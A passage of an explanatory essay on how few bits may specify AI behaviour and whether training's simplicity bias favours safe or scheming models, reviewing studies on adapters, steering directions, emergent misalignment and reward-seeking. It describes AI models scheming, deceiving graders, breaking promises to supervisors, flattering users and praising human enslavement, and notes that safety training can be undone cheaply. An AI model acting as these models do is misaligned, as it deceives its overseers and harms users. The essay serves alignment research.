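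One can also store an adapter, a small set of added weights. A 4,096 × 4,096 table of weights has about 16.8 million entries, but multiplying one column of 4,096 numbers by one row of 4,096 gives an adjustment for every entry from only 8,192 numbers. This technique is called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA.

All these programs waste bits. A prompt or training example specifies one exact wording when many others would work as well, and an ordinary adapter uses 16 bits for every number, even when fewer would do. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also tried combining stored examples with a few added weights, but found no shorter programs. Either the limits are already fairly tight or the combination was poor.

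The count also excludes Python's libraries, so in principle somebody could hide an entire solution in a library (the researchers did not). It excludes the search for a program too. For a mathematics adapter, the count includes only the adapter's own numbers, although finding them took training on 395,000 problems.

### A few hundred bytes of mathematics

With a program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes), Olmo3-32B, an open model with about 32 billion weights, correctly answered 72.2 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems. Without such a program, none of the three pretrained models in the study got more than 29.6 per cent. If this program was one of those that store a prompt, its Python script took up 3,704 bits, leaving about 650 for the prompt. Another program, of 3,992 bits, raised the smaller Olmo3-7B's score for translating English into French from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, a 100-point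 scale for how closely a translation matches a reference text.

Further improvement required much longer programs. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4 per cent in mathematics with a program of about 1.2 million bits, which is the size of one photograph and 275 times as long as the first program. Even the longest programs did not do much better.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models at different stages of training. With random weights, no program got Olmo3-7B to solve more than 1.1 per cent of the mathematics problems. After pretraining, it could reach 67.6 per cent, but this took a program of about 5 million bits, or 625 kilobytes. After post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits made hardly any difference.

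Part of this drop comes from how the bits are counted. Olmo3's post-training used about 45 billion tokens, including the practice problems for this test. Whatever the model learned from them is now in its weights, which the count leaves out.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) made the adapter far smaller. They fixed a set of random adjustments to the model's weights in advance and trained only the numbers that set how much of each to apply. Training thirteen such numbers, which take up 26 bytes, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 76 to 91 per cent on the same kind of school mathematics.

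This worked well only with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and earns a reward for each right answer. When the researchers trained it to imitate written solutions instead, adjusting 13 numbers got it to 83 per cent. They suggest that a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt, but that bit is relevant to the task. A written solution contains far more information, most of it about wording, and a model trained to imitate it has to fit all of that information.

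The 26 bytes probably didn't teach the model mathematics. Morris and colleagues suggest that it already had the knowledge and that training changed only its style, for instance by encouraging longer working. In another of their set-ups, the same model scored 88.2 per cent before any of this training, so much of the 15-point gain may come from how it presented its answers. Qwen models may also have seen similar problems in pretraining, while training fewer than five numbers barely improved a Llama model. There was still a real gain on six harder mathematics tests, where training 13 numbers raised the average from 40.3 to 50.1, compared with 55.2 for training all 7.6 billion weights.

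With so few numbers to set, the usual training methods become unnecessary. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) loaded one candidate setting into the model, counted how many problems the model solved, and used a statistical model of the results so far to choose the next setting. This method needs only a score for each setting. In tests on ten models from four families, it matched or beat reinforcement learning overall with up to four numbers, while using about 30 per cent as much computation.

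### From skill to conduct

These results concern skills, which are easy to score. Mathematics problems have an answer key, and translations have a reference text. The study's third task, following instructions, is scored on rules such as "use only lowercase". A model could get full marks on all three and still deceive its users, so none of these lengths is an estimate of how many bits honesty or corrigibility would take.

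More direct evidence comes from models' internal activity. At each layer, this activity is a list of several thousand numbers, and a direction is a fixed list of the same length. A single number measures how strongly the activity lines up with that direction, and researchers can read or change it. A direction of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes 8 kilobytes.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) computes a direction for misconduct from 50 prompts, each with one bad response and one good one. For each prompt, the model's average activity over the good response is subtracted from its average over the bad one. The direction is the mean of these 50 differences. The paper warns that it may also capture differences in content or style. If the bad responses happened to be curter than the good ones, for example, the direction would partly measure curtness.

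*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found one direction that was both necessary and sufficient for refusal in the chat models it tested. This now looks too simple, because *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability. But pushing a model along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing more harmful requests and refusing more harmless ones. The directions seem to share a core, with extra components that affect how the model words its refusal.

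Something similar may hold for misconduct in general. Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in many other ways. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces this to a small group of directions already present in the model before the narrow training. Removing those directions from the model's activations throughout training reduced general misconduct to 0.0 per cent.

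A second experiment complicates that result. The researchers kept only the part of each weight update that lined up with the same directions. Misconduct fell by 58.5 per cent, and the model learned the narrow behaviour only about half as well. If the retained part had been responsible for the misconduct, the misconduct should have persisted. A direction that appears in a model's activity when it misbehaves is therefore a poor guide to which weight changes cause the misbehaviour.

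Small sets of examples can also change a model's behavior. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes models that researchers deliberately made worse to study them. About 20 examples, repeated ten times, were enough to create a sycophantic model, which flatters its users or agrees with them too readily. Creating a model that hacks its rewards took about 1,000 examples.

For the sycophantic model, the upper limit depends heavily on whether we measure the adapter or the training examples and script. The researchers used adapters that contain tens of millions of numbers in a model of this size, so storing one takes tens of megabytes or more. The 20 examples would take 20,000 bits in total if each were 1,000 characters long (an assumed figure) and compressed to one bit per character. A short training script would bring the total to about 3 kilobytes.

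That figure is little guide to the cost of honesty, which is much harder to test for than flattery.

### The size of a written constitution

Some AI developers write down how they want their models to behave, and the length of such a document is easy to estimate. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which describes the behaviour it wants and explains why. According to *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026), the constitution plays a crucial part in training, although the models may not always live up to it.

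Jankowski (2026), in *I read the Claude Constitution so you don't have to*, puts its length at 23,000 words. At about 6.5 characters per word, counting spaces, that makes roughly 150,000 characters. If we assume one bit per character, the compressed document takes

23,000 × 6.5 × 1 ≈ 150,000 bits ≈ 19 kilobytes

About eight such documents would fit in the photograph-sized program that got Olmo3-32B to 78.4 per cent in mathematics.

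The assumption of one bit per character goes back to Claude Shannon, who had people guess the next letter of a text. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) explains that an alphabet of 26 letters and a space could carry about 4.8 bits per character, but English carries only about one because it is so predictable. The paper's own measurement, made with a language model on short stories, was 2.56 nats per token, or about 3.7 bits. Willison (2026) reports that the constitution is over 35,000 tokens long, which comes to about 16 kilobytes at that rate.

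One bit per character is a rough figure. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that the bits needed per character keep falling as a model is given more of the preceding text, up to at least 10,000 characters. The figure also depends on the compressor. *Know Your Limits* (2025) reports 0.85 bits per character of Wikipedia text for a method based on language models, against 2.58 for gzip, an ordinary file compressor. At gzip's rate the constitution would take 48 kilobytes, so the 19-kilobyte estimate assumes that the receiver has a model that predicts English well.

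In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained models on a much shorter text, a single principle that was roughly "do what's best for humanity". That phrase takes about 130 bits even in a code that treats every letter as equally likely. The largest models became harmless assistants that expressed no interest in things like power, though more detailed constitutions gave finer control over particular harms.

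Anthropic had a similar experience with its 2023 constitution. One broad principle of three sentences "worked remarkably well", whereas much longer and more specific principles tended to make the model generalise worse. The 2026 constitution is still very long, but much of it explains the reasons for its guidance, and Anthropic says it generally prefers cultivating judgment to imposing rules.

These figures measure the length of a text, not task complexity as Vergara-Browne and colleagues define it. The length would be an upper limit on task complexity only if the text came with a procedure for using it and a score showing that the model then behaves as intended. Training on written principles is such a procedure, but nobody has a score that covers all the behavior the constitution prescribes.

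### Pointing to a concept

A sentence or a direction can be this short because it only refers to something the model already has. Similarly, you can use a single number to mean "elephant" only with someone who already knows what an elephant is.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues prove an inequality that makes this precise:

C(T, s) ≤ C(T, s | θ) + K(θ) + constant

Here K(θ) is the length of the shortest description of the model. Olmo3-32B takes about 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, or about 51 after ordinary file compression. A complete description of how to get 72.2 per cent in school mathematics by this route therefore takes about 51 gigabytes plus 545 bytes. There may be a much shorter description that leaves out the model's unrelated knowledge, but we can't tell from the 545 bytes whether one exists or how long it would be.

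But a developer who already has the model may need only a pointer, just as a library's shelf mark lets a reader find a book without containing its text. The premise that safe conduct takes too many bits to specify is therefore much weaker for a pretrained network than for an untrained one.

A pointer to a concept selects the model's own version of that concept, including any errors in it. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, expect Claude to reason with human concepts by default because it learned from human text. But *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) warns that a model that has to do what is "good for humanity" will fill in the meaning from its training data, which may favour some perspectives over others in ways that are hard to notice before deployment.

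Choosing among concepts takes few bits. If a model had a thousand concepts related to honesty, ten bits would be enough to pick one. But the developer also has to know which concept they have picked, and the thousand may include both "what is true" and "what the rater will believe". If the model's version of the concept is wrong, the developer has to describe the correction, which may be one reason a detailed constitution gives finer control than a single sentence.

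Good conduct that can be described briefly is also easier to undo. If adding a direction to a model's activity makes it more careful, subtracting that direction may make it less careful, and changing the sign takes one bit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, which found that further training can compromise a model's safety even when the people training it don't intend this. Training a model to misbehave also takes little computation. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a run that trained a model into narrow misconduct took between 20 and 75 minutes on a single graphics processor.

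Outsiders can still prompt a model whose developers keep its weights private, even though they can't add adapters to it. At one bit per character, a 1,000-character prompt carries 1,000 bits, more than the 650 or so that may have been enough to unlock Olmo3-32B's mathematical ability. For models with public weights, Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using task complexity to judge the risk. If the weights hardly shorten the shortest program for a harmful task, releasing them does not make that task easier. The same method could put an upper limit on how many bits it takes to undo a model's safety training.

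## Whether a preference for simplicity favours safe models

A few bits may be enough to point a pretrained model at honesty, but a few bits can also point it at almost any other concept it has. If training prefers short descriptions, the goal a model learns depends on which of the goals that fit the training data has the shortest description. Some alignment researchers worry that this will be an unintended goal, and that the model will behave well during training only because doing so helps it achieve that goal later. They call this scheming. The worry applies to ordinary networks and, unlike the malign prior argument, does not involve simulated worlds.

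### Why the simplest goal may not be the intended one

Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. In his report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares four kinds of model that could earn full reward. An episode here means one attempt at a task.

| What the model pursues | Why it collects coins during training |
|---|---|
| Gold coins in this episode, as intended | Coins are its goal |
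| Something that went along with coins, such as anything gold-coloured | Everything gold-coloured in training was a coin |
| Reward in this episode | Coins earn reward |
| A long-term goal, such as as much gold as possible over all time | If it did badly, the developers would change it |

The model in the last row is a schemer. It would have the same reason to collect coins if its goal were hydrogen, paperclips or power, whereas the other three models earn full reward only if their goals are fairly specific.

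Evan Hubinger builds his simplicity argument on this difference. He measures the simplicity of a network by imagining that someone rewrites its algorithm in ordinary code and counts the length of the program. In his toy analysis, every candidate model has the same understanding of the world and the same method of planning, so that

K(model) ≈ K(world model) + K(planning method) + K(goal)

and only the last term differs. Training can choose a schemer's goal from an enormous range, and the shortest goal in a large range is likely to be shorter than the shortest in a small one. If training favours short programs, it should therefore favour schemers.

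Carlsmith doubts that only the last term differs. A schemer has to work out that behaving well serves its goal, and when to stop, and this reasoning may require machinery that the other models don't need. He has since said he thinks this extra work matters more than any advantage from a simpler goal.

The intended goal may also be short. People who expect schemers often imagine an intended goal like "act in accordance with human values", but a goal like "collect gold coins in this episode" is not obviously longer than its rivals. Hubinger himself, with co-authors, suggested that "minimise next-token prediction error" is about as simple as the simplest long-term goals, which is one reason he worries less about scheming during language model pretraining. Carlsmith says he is confused about why the prediction goal would be much simpler than "get reward in this episode".

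### What twenty bits are worth

Carlsmith estimates how many parameters a schemer could save by having a simpler goal. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1 per cent of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and has at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes up at most about a million parameters on average. A goal that avoided representing honesty altogether would therefore save at most about a millionth of the model's parameters.

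But a schemer must also represent honesty, because it has to understand what its developers want in order to pass their tests. All four models need much the same concepts, so the relevant quantity is the conditional description length, which is how much more description it takes to make a concept the goal once the model has that concept. Hubinger sometimes calls this extra part a pointer, which works like an instruction to "go for that".

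Suppose a model has a million concepts that could serve as goals, so 20 bits are enough to specify any of them. A concept with a privileged short code might take only a bit or two, so a schemer could save at most 18 or 19 bits.

Under a 2^−L prior, where L is the length of a goal's description in bits, a goal that takes 20 fewer bits to describe is about a million times as likely. But a trillion parameters at 16 bits each hold 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so the saving is only about one part in 800 billion of the model's capacity. Carlsmith makes a similar calculation with 2⁵⁰ possible goals. Pointing to one of them takes at most 50 bits on average, and even if each bit took up a whole parameter, the pointer would use one part in 20 billion of a trillion-parameter model.

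How much the saving matters depends on why training prefers simplicity. The reason Carlsmith finds most convincing is that a simpler algorithm leaves more parameters free for other work that earns reward. In that case, saving 20 bits hardly matters, because freeing them would scarcely change the reward. The other possible reason is that randomly drawn weights already favour simple functions exponentially, as Mingard and colleagues found in small networks. If the prior probability of a goal that takes L bits to describe then falls as 2^(−αL), saving 20 bits makes the goal about a million times as likely when α is 1, a thousand times when α is 0.5, and four times when α is 0.1. Nobody has measured α for the goals of a large language model, or shown that a single number would describe the decline.

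Carlsmith also considers a toy model in which concepts sit in a numbered list. Suppose the intended goal is at location 12,634, reward is at 35,364, and some goal suitable for a schemer is among the first hundred. Specifying these locations takes about 14, 16 and 7 bits respectively, so the schemer's goal has a seven-bit advantage over the intended one, or a factor of 128 when α is 1. This favours schemers only if suitable goals come early in the list. A network trained heavily on honesty or helpfulness might end up with short pointers to those concepts because it uses them often. Carlsmith points out that if concepts that matter in training become easier to pursue, this helps the intended goal and reward as well as the schemer's goal.

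If such concepts have no advantage, the argument has the strange implication that a model trained only to collect coins might end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen, because hydrogen happened to have the shortest pointer. Carlsmith is sceptical of this. Most stories about scheming involve goals that develop from the training tasks, and in those stories the path training takes matters as well as the length of the pointer to the final goal.

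### Counting goals

The simplicity argument compares the length of the shortest goal in each group, and a related argument compares the number of goals. Many more goals would lead a model to scheme than would lead it to earn full reward without scheming, so we should take the possibility of scheming seriously unless we know that training disfavours schemers.

Having more possible scheming goals makes a schemer more likely, but longer goals make it less likely. If the one intended goal takes 20 bits, it has a weight of 2^−20. A thousand scheming goals of 30 bits each have a combined weight of 1,000 × 2^−30, which is almost the same. A schemer with any particular one of those goals would be about a thousand times less likely than the intended model, but a schemer of some kind would be about as likely. Anyone who counts goals without giving their lengths is therefore assuming that the lengths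 are roughly equal.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued against the counting argument in 2024 by applying the same reasoning to overfitting, where a network fits its training data but fails on new cases. Far more functions overfit than generalise. In Mingard and colleagues' experiment, about 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fitted the training data. Someone who counted them would have expected the networks to fail on new inputs, but the networks predicted well on simple targets. Belrose and Pope concluded that counting gives no evidence about what training will produce.

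They also questioned whether goals can be counted. Spreading probability evenly over goals makes sense only if a goal is a basic component of a network, like a slot that training fills with one item from a list. If "goal" is only a convenient summary of what a network does, there is no such list, and the count depends on how behaviour is divided up.

Carlsmith replied that expecting overfitting might have been reasonable before anyone had evidence about it. If a town has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, and all we know about Bob is that he ate out, we should give a fairly high probability that he ate Chinese food. If we then learn that he played golf last week, although the town has more cinemas than golf courses, we learn that counting can mislead, but little about what he likes to eat. Carlsmith also replied that a person who buys a flight because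 she wants to be in New York has a goal in a perfectly robust sense, and that an AI capable of similar planning would too.

The overfitting example still shows that training can overcome a numerical disadvantage of more than a billion billion to one, so a large number of possible schemers is weak evidence that training will produce one, unless something else favours them. But it does not show that training disfavours schemers. The obvious explanation for why networks generalise is that training favours simple functions, and that leads back to Hubinger's argument. A schemer is also not overfitting in the ordinary sense, because it pursues the same goal during and after training, and its behaviour changes because its circumstances change.

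### The choice of computer again

Calculating with a simplicity prior does not settle whether a preference for simplicity favours safe models. One could list the goals that pass training, weight each by its length, and add up the weights of the dangerous ones, but the answer can be nearly anything.

Whether a simplicity prior favours safe models can depend on the computer used to define it. Suppose U is a universal computer, and c is a goal that passes every test in training but would be catastrophic afterwards. A second computer, V, checks the first ten bits of each program. If they are all ones, V runs the rest of the program as U would. If it finds a zero, V stops reading and outputs c. V can do everything U can, with programs only ten bits longer. But if a program's bits are chosen by coin tosses, the first ten are all ones with probability 1/1,024, so c has at least 1,023/1,024 of the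 total weight. Under this prior, the probability of catastrophe is above 99.9 per cent. If V outputs the intended goal instead of c, the probability is below 0.1 per cent.

Unless we specify the computer used to measure simplicity, a preference for simplicity doesn't limit the probability of any outcome that is possible but not certain. Training data can't correct the choice of computer, because every goal in the calculation has already passed training.

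The language that matters is the one that training in effect uses, rather than a contrived one like V or a natural programming language. It depends on the architecture, the initial weights, the learning rule and, for a pretrained model, everything the model has already learned. Carlsmith prefers to measure simplicity by counting the parameters an algorithm uses, partly because this avoids choosing a language and concerns something training has to work with. But this still requires a way to tell how many parameters an algorithm uses in a network that contains billions, many of which make no difference.

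### Free energy

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades, provides one such measure. It concerns a Bayesian learner, which starts with a prior over all possible weights and updates it on the data. For a region of weights around one solution, the theory defines a quantity called free energy:

F ≈ nL + k log n

n is the number of examples, L is the solution's average loss on them, k measures its effective complexity, and log is the natural logarithm. The learner gives the region a probability proportional to e^(−F), so solutions with lower free energy are more probable.

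The number k describes how precisely the weights have to be set. Suppose changing one weight by w raises the loss by w². To keep the loss within 0.0001 of its minimum, the weight must lie in an interval 0.02 wide. If the loss rises by only w⁴, the interval is 0.2 wide. In general, the volume of weights whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum shrinks in proportion to ε^k. In the first case k is 1/2, and in the second it is 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to k, so a network with a billion weights can have a solution with a k of 10.

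With n examples, the learner can barely distinguish weights whose losses differ by less than about 1/n. A region therefore contributes a volume of about n^(−k), and the negative logarithm of that is k log n, the second term of the formula.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, apply the formula to two solutions, one simple but misaligned and the other complex but aligned. The aligned solution has the lower loss, so the developers have specified what they want correctly. Let the simple solution have a k of 10, the aligned one a k of 110, and the difference in loss be 0.001 per example. The learner prefers the misaligned solution as long as

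n / log n < (110 − 10) / 0.001 = 100,000

which holds until n reaches about 1.4 million.

| Examples | Penalty on the misaligned solution for its higher loss | Penalty on the aligned solution for its greater complexity | Which the learner prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 1,151 | Misaligned |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,382 | Misaligned |
| 1,400,000 | 1,400 | 1,415 | Misaligned |
| 1,500,000 | 1,500 | 1,422 | Aligned |

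The switch is abrupt because the probabilities depend exponentially on these numbers. At 1.4 million examples, the odds are still about four million to one in favour of the misaligned solution. At 1.5 million, they are overwhelmingly against it.

Marty and colleagues' two-part code gave a similar rule for when a digit classifier would switch from colour to shape, but there the complex rule had a fixed extra length. Under the free-energy formula, its penalty grows slowly with the amount of data, because more data require more precise weights. This matters when the two solutions fit equally well. Under a universal prior, "say what is true" and "say what the rater will believe" keep the same relative weight as long as they agree on every example. Under the free-energy formula, the odds in favour of the simpler one are about n raised to the power of the difference in k. After a million examples,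 a difference of 1 gives odds of about a million to one, the same as a 20-bit difference in length under a 2^−L prior, and further examples on which the two agree strengthen the preference.

The formula is an approximation for large n, and it leaves out terms that could matter when n is small. It also describes Bayesian learning, while developers train networks by gradient descent, adjusting the weights a little at a time to reduce the loss. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite some evidence that the two behave alike. Carroll and colleagues trained transformers to continue number patterns in which each prompt followed its own linear rule. The networks first approached a general solution that could handle new rules, then moved to a more complex one based on memorised rules from the training data. According to the formula, a Bayesian learner would switch in the same order as data accumulate.

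In that experiment the simple solution was the one that worked on new cases, but in the worked example it was the dangerous one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect the dangerous case to be common in alignment, because a constitution with thousands of pages of specifications would create many opportunities for heuristics that are right on most inputs. They add that developers often shrink a finished model to fit on a phone or a robot by deleting weights or storing them less precisely. This also trades accuracy for simplicity, so it could make the problem worse.

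### A mouse that goes to the corner

Reinforcement learning does not fit the original theory, because the learner earns rewards instead of predicting labels, and its own actions determine what data it sees. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extend the theory to this case. They replace loss with regret, which is how much reward a policy gives up compared with the best possible policy. A Bayesian learner should then move from a simple policy to a better but more complex one at the n for which

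n / log n = (difference in k) / (difference in regret)

They tested this on a simulated mouse looking for cheese in an 11 × 11 grid. In one run, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and in a random square in the rest. Training went through three stages:

1. The mouse moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was.
2. It headed for the top-left region by a definite route, passing through the cheese on the way if it could.
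3. It went straight to the cheese.

Regret dropped sharply and the estimate of k jumped at each change of stage. In the first stage, k averaged 28.4 over 25 runs. The network had 15 convolutional layers, so this effective complexity was tiny compared with the number of weights. During the last stage, the estimate fell gradually although the mouse's behaviour barely changed, which suggests that training was producing simpler implementations of the same behaviour.

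A developer who stopped training in the second stage would have a mouse that goes to the corner and often finds cheese. More episodes with the cheese elsewhere would increase this policy's regret and so make the third stage begin sooner. If the cheese were always in the corner, the mouse would gain nothing by tracking it, and the formula gives no reason to expect it ever to start. The same problem arises with honesty on questions that no rater can check, but it is easy to fix in the mouse's case because anyone can move the cheese.

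The theorem requires conditions that hold in this grid, such as the mouse's moves having predictable results. Elliott and colleagues say the exact relationship between their Bayesian learner and gradient descent remains open. The evidence comes from one very small world, but it shows, with complexity measured rather than guessed, that reinforcement learning can settle on a simple policy before a better one.

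### When narrow training produces broad misconduct

Nobody can list a language model's policies as one can a mouse's, but experiments can show which of two generalisations the model adopts. The best-known result is a surprising one that Jan Betley and colleagues named emergent misalignment. In February 2025 they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked it open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of eight questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Some praised the enslavement of humans or gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

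In the control experiments, a model trained on secure code showed no such change. Neither did a model trained on the same flawed code when the requests explained that it was for a class on computer security. The code itself was therefore not the cause. The change seems to have depended on what the answers implied about the character of whoever wrote them.

Both a narrow rule, "put security flaws in code", and a broad rule, something like "be malicious", fit the original training data. The broad rule is shorter for a pretrained model, because the model was already trained on a great deal of text about malicious people. The narrow rule then amounts to "be malicious, but only when writing code", which needs an extra condition. If both rules had to be written out from scratch, the narrow one would look shorter, since it needs no theory of malice.

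Anna Soligo and colleagues tested this idea more directly with models trained on harmful medical advice. Ordinary training produced broad misconduct. To get a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, they had to add a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. So the narrow solution exists and a model can learn it, but training does not go there by itself. They compared the two solutions in several ways:

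- For a given size of change to the weights, the general solution fitted the training data better.
- When they added random noise to the learned change, the general solution held up better.
- When they removed the penalty and went on training, the narrow model drifted towards the general solution.

The second finding is roughly equivalent to a low k, since a solution that tolerates noise occupies a larger volume of weights. They also found that the general direction had more influence on the model's predictions of ordinary text, as expected if pretraining had already made it important. This fits the earlier evidence that such training uses directions already present in the model.

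This is fairly good evidence that training favours the generalisation that is simpler for the pretrained model, and that humans are bad at guessing which one that is. Soligo and colleagues report that a group of experts, given a description of the experiment before publication, failed to predict emergent misalignment. The models gave bad answers openly and pursued no consistent long-term plan, so they were not scheming. The result therefore supports one premise of Hubinger's argument, that training favours simplicity, but not his conclusion.

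### Learning what the grader wants

Reward has more direct evidence than the other unintended goals in Carlsmith's comparison. Modern language models train on tasks that an automatic grader scores, and a model can learn either to do the task or to satisfy the grader. If the grader is accurate, both earn the same reward.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to distinguish reward-seeking models from models that care about what their developers want. They train two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, a grader rewards finishing the task and the company's leadership values honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership values finishing the task. Each copy then gets a task on which it has promised a supervisor to be honest, but which it can finish only by breaking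 that promise. If the model cares about what its developers want, its behaviour should depend on the leadership's preference, and if it is a reward-seeker, on the grader's.

They could have stated these preferences in the prompt, but a capable model may infer that it is being tested and choose the answer it predicts the testers want. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Putting the beliefs into the weights makes such guessing less likely.

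The models were checkpoints, saved at different times, from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capability and included no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

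The pattern was similar for programming style, where nothing moral is at stake. The models' average tendency to follow the grader on matters such as quotation marks, measured over 14 coding tests, rose during training. Their preference changed much less when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and developers, so training had apparently increased the influence of graders in particular. Deliberately training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to reward hack raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

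Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent in general, because both sets of documents lowered the earlier checkpoint's rate of broken promises well below where it had started. This affects the individual rates more than the difference between them. A larger doubt is whether the trend holds for other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models were trained differently, so this does not refute the o3 result, but it does mean that reinforcement learning need not produce reward-seekers.

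The explanation may lie in the pressures each training run applied. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make particular traits more common during reinforcement learning. One such pressure may be the variety of training tasks. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to support the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In that model, reward-seeking reasoning that is rare at the start can become dominant if training is varied enough. The variety needed follows a power law in the starting probability of that reasoning.

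A simpler calculation shows how training in more environments can favour reward-seeking over a trick that starts out more common. Suppose training lasts 1,000 steps, and each step makes strategies that earn reward 1% more common relative to those that don't. A trick that works in only one environment starts out 1,000 times as common as reward-seeking. With one environment, both strategies earn reward at every step, so their ratio never changes. With ten environments of 100 steps each, the trick grows by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, while reward-seeking grows by 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. Reward-seeking ends up nearly eight times as common as the trick.

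A description-length argument supports the same conclusion. A description of separate habits for each environment gets longer as environments are added, while "find out what the grader wants and do it" is one rule, and a short one for a model that already has the concept of a grader. Developers usually vary the training environments to discourage shortcuts, for example by putting the mouse's cheese in new places. This works against shortcuts that fail in some environments, but pleasing the grader fails only where the grader can tell that something is wrong.

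However, "do what the developers intend" is also a single rule that works everywhere. If the graders reward what the developers intend, this rule would grow exactly as fast as reward-seeking in the calculation, and whichever of the two started out more common would stay ahead. Where graders make mistakes, reward-seeking gets slightly more reward, so each mistake makes it more common relative to the other rule. Variety thus explains why a general strategy should win, but which one wins depends on the graders' accuracy and the model's starting point.

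### Whether good conduct can be the simple generalisation

If bad conduct learned in narrow training spreads because "be malicious" is a short rule for a pretrained model, good conduct might spread for the same reason. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that good conduct does spread. They used reinforcement learning to train OpenAI models on realistic situations designed to bring out beneficial traits. The models improved on dozens of benchmarks of aligned and beneficial behaviour, including in domains the training had not covered, and the improvement persisted when people pushed the models to behave badly.

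OpenAI did not publish the training data, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, built their own. Their target traits included truthfulness, corrigibility and openness about the model's own reasoning. They trained GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 prompts per step. The model improved in domains held back from training and on separate alignment benchmarks, and it became better at resisting prompts that told it to adopt a harmful persona. The gains were much weaker on two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their artificial data were not good enough to teach those models much, and that newer models have less room to improve.

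These results are only roughly the reverse of emergent misalignment, because the training was broader. Betley and colleagues trained a model on one narrow fault and it developed many others, whereas both of these teams trained on a range of good traits in realistic settings. A model could improve on a new benchmark because it had learned a general disposition to behave well, or because the benchmark resembled something in its training. It would be stronger evidence of a general disposition if training on secure code alone made a model more honest about medicine.

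Reward-seeking also makes the benchmarks harder to interpret. The late o3 checkpoint broke its promise only 9 per cent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Someone who tested it only under that belief would have thought it quite honest. A model that has learned from thousands of graded examples that graders like truthfulness and corrigibility should do well on tests of both, whether or not it would behave the same way when it didn't expect to be graded. Resistance to harmful personas is some evidence of a stable disposition, but a reward-seeker would also resist them if it expected graders to approve. Højmark and colleagues could apply their method to models trained this way by teaching one copy that graders no longer reward honesty and seeing whether it stays honest.

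The medical experiments give one reason for hope. Soligo and colleagues found that training favours a rule without an exception over the same rule with one, and "be honest, except when nobody can check" has an exception. A model that already had a good concept of honesty would need extra bits to learn when to drop it. But "do what the grader rewards" has no exception either, so a preference for rules without exceptions does nothing to rule it out. A model following that rule would be honest for as long as graders rewarded honesty.

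## Ways of building safety-relevant priors into AI systems

Developers can try to make a model favor honesty over pleasing the grader, rather than leave the choice to chance. They could build this preference into an explicit prior, the reward function or the text the model reads before post-training. They could also teach it through written principles or through how they label and select training examples.

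### A prior learned from human judgement

Paul Christiano argued in 2020 that a neural network's prior is a safety problem. The prior is poor by human standards because it leaves out logic, cause and effect, and the fact that the learner exists. An agent that reasoned about these things would predict better. Training might therefore produce such an agent inside the network more easily than a direct model of the world, and the agent could have its own goals. Christiano's preferred remedy was to give the system a prior so good that no agent inside the system could do better.

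Nobody can write such a prior by hand, so he proposed learning one from people:

1. People read a note of background claims about the world, Z, and judge how plausible it is.
2. Taking the note as true, they predict the label y of each training case x.
3. Networks learn to imitate both kinds of judgement, because there are far too many cases for people to handle.
4. A search finds the note that maximises log P(Z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, Z).
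5. People use the winning note to answer new questions, and another network learns to imitate those answers.

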